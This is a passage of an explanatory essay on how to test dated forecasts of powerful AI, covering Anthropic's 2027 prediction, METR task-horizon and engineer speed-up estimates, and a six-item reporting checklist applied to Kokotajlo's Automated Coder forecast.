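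The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such signs in its project with two groups whose estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. One of the best near-term questions was whether evaluators would find dangerous autonomous abilities in an AI system before 2030. Participants' answers implied that resolving this question would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point on average. Most of the disagreement was evidently about what would happen after 2030, or how the world would respond.

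Shorter forecasts are easier to test this way. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. It gave no probability, and its wording elsewhere ranged from "could emerge" to "will be built". *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research in late 2025, restated the forecast in terms that events could disprove. It assumed that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance, and gave the prediction a 6% chance.

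By the post's standard, the prediction fails if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems are obviously incapable of all of the following:

- fully or almost fully automating AI research and development;
- doing nearly all the remote work of scientific research at any one company in most relevant fields;
- automating the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

To find earlier signs, the author compressed *AI 2027* until powerful AI arrived in March 2027.

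| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does the engineering | All |

The author's own forecast for the end of 2026 was a speed-up of about 1.75 and success on most tasks that take nearly a day, which is close to the forecast in the first row. The rival views therefore differed widely well before the deadline.

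The two kinds of sign now differ in how closely they match the compressed timeline. METR's leading task horizon in November was about 40 hours. Redwood halves METR's figures to estimate performance on engineering tasks inside an AI company, which gives 20 hours, or two and a half working days. That is more than the author expected but far behind the compressed timeline. The speed-up looks closer to schedule. Redwood estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's assessment that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Taken at face value, these figures imply that engineers are about ten times as fast, a larger speed-up than in the September row. But METR's estimate has a wide margin of error, and engineering accounts for only part of the gain if AI is also helping researchers choose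 experiments, as it may be.

The author had committed to expecting powerful AI sooner if progress fell between the two forecasts, and had said that Anthropic should probably expect it later in that case. That commitment makes it harder for either side to claim any result as a victory. It would have been more useful with a rule for interpreting conflicting signs.

Some signs don't help to tell rival forecasts apart. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood considers the share of code written by AI a poor measure, because AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed when they estimated that it sped them up by only 20% to 40%. Someone who expected powerful AI in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2040 could both have predicted a high share.

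Anthropic did not write the July 2027 test, so it could say that it meant something else by "powerful AI". The author asks for corrections to the definition, which is best settled before the deadline. Outsiders may also have to wait for the result if Anthropic keeps its strongest system private.

### Six items to report

The checks so far apply to forecasts with enough published detail to examine. Costa, whose audit found large gaps in the public record, lists six things a dated AI forecast should report at minimum. Kokotajlo's August forecast of an Automated Coder is a good test case for this list because he and his colleagues disclose more than most forecasters. The table covers the speed-up method, which they weighted most heavily.

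| Costa's item | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|
| The target, the population it covers and the quantity estimated | Mostly reported: the arrival date of an Automated Coder, which the forecasters define, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| The benchmark, its version and the link between versions | Partly reported: two surveys of Anthropic's staff, with no formal link between them |
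| The exact model, tools, judge and computing budget | Partly reported: the models are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the staff judged their own speed-up |
| The observations behind the growth rate, and how the forecaster treats missing data | Partly reported: two survey results seven months apart, with a correction for Mythos Preview being above trend, but no treatment of missing data from other companies |
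| The sources, how far they depend on one another, and any independent replication | Partly reported: the surveys, METR's experiment, a private estimate by Greenblatt, and the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt |
| A frozen plan for scoring the method | Missing: the forecast is dated and archived, but has no scoring rule |

The second item shows that part of the apparent rise from 1.25 to 4 could come from asking different people and averaging their answers differently. The first survey's figure is a median among staff whom Anthropic selected from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, while the second survey's is a geometric mean. The two figures alone imply that the speed-up minus one doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo used five months, a sensible allowance for weak data, but a reader can't tell how much of that allowance is for the differences between the surveys.

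The fifth item shows how little independent evidence there is. Kokotajlo chose the longer doubling time partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower, so their agreement with him on that point does not independently confirm it. Greenblatt's estimate of the present speed-up is private, so outsiders cannot check how he reached it.

A forecaster could report all six items on Costa's list and still be wrong about whether an Automated Coder will arrive in November 2027. But two of the gaps would be easy to close. Anthropic could ask the same group of staff the same question every quarter and publish the same kind of average each time. Kokotajlo could name a panel to decide whether an Automated Coder exists at the end of each year, and commit to grading the probability he had given with a Brier score. In August he gave about a 10% chance of one by January 2027, so the first score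 would be due within weeks.
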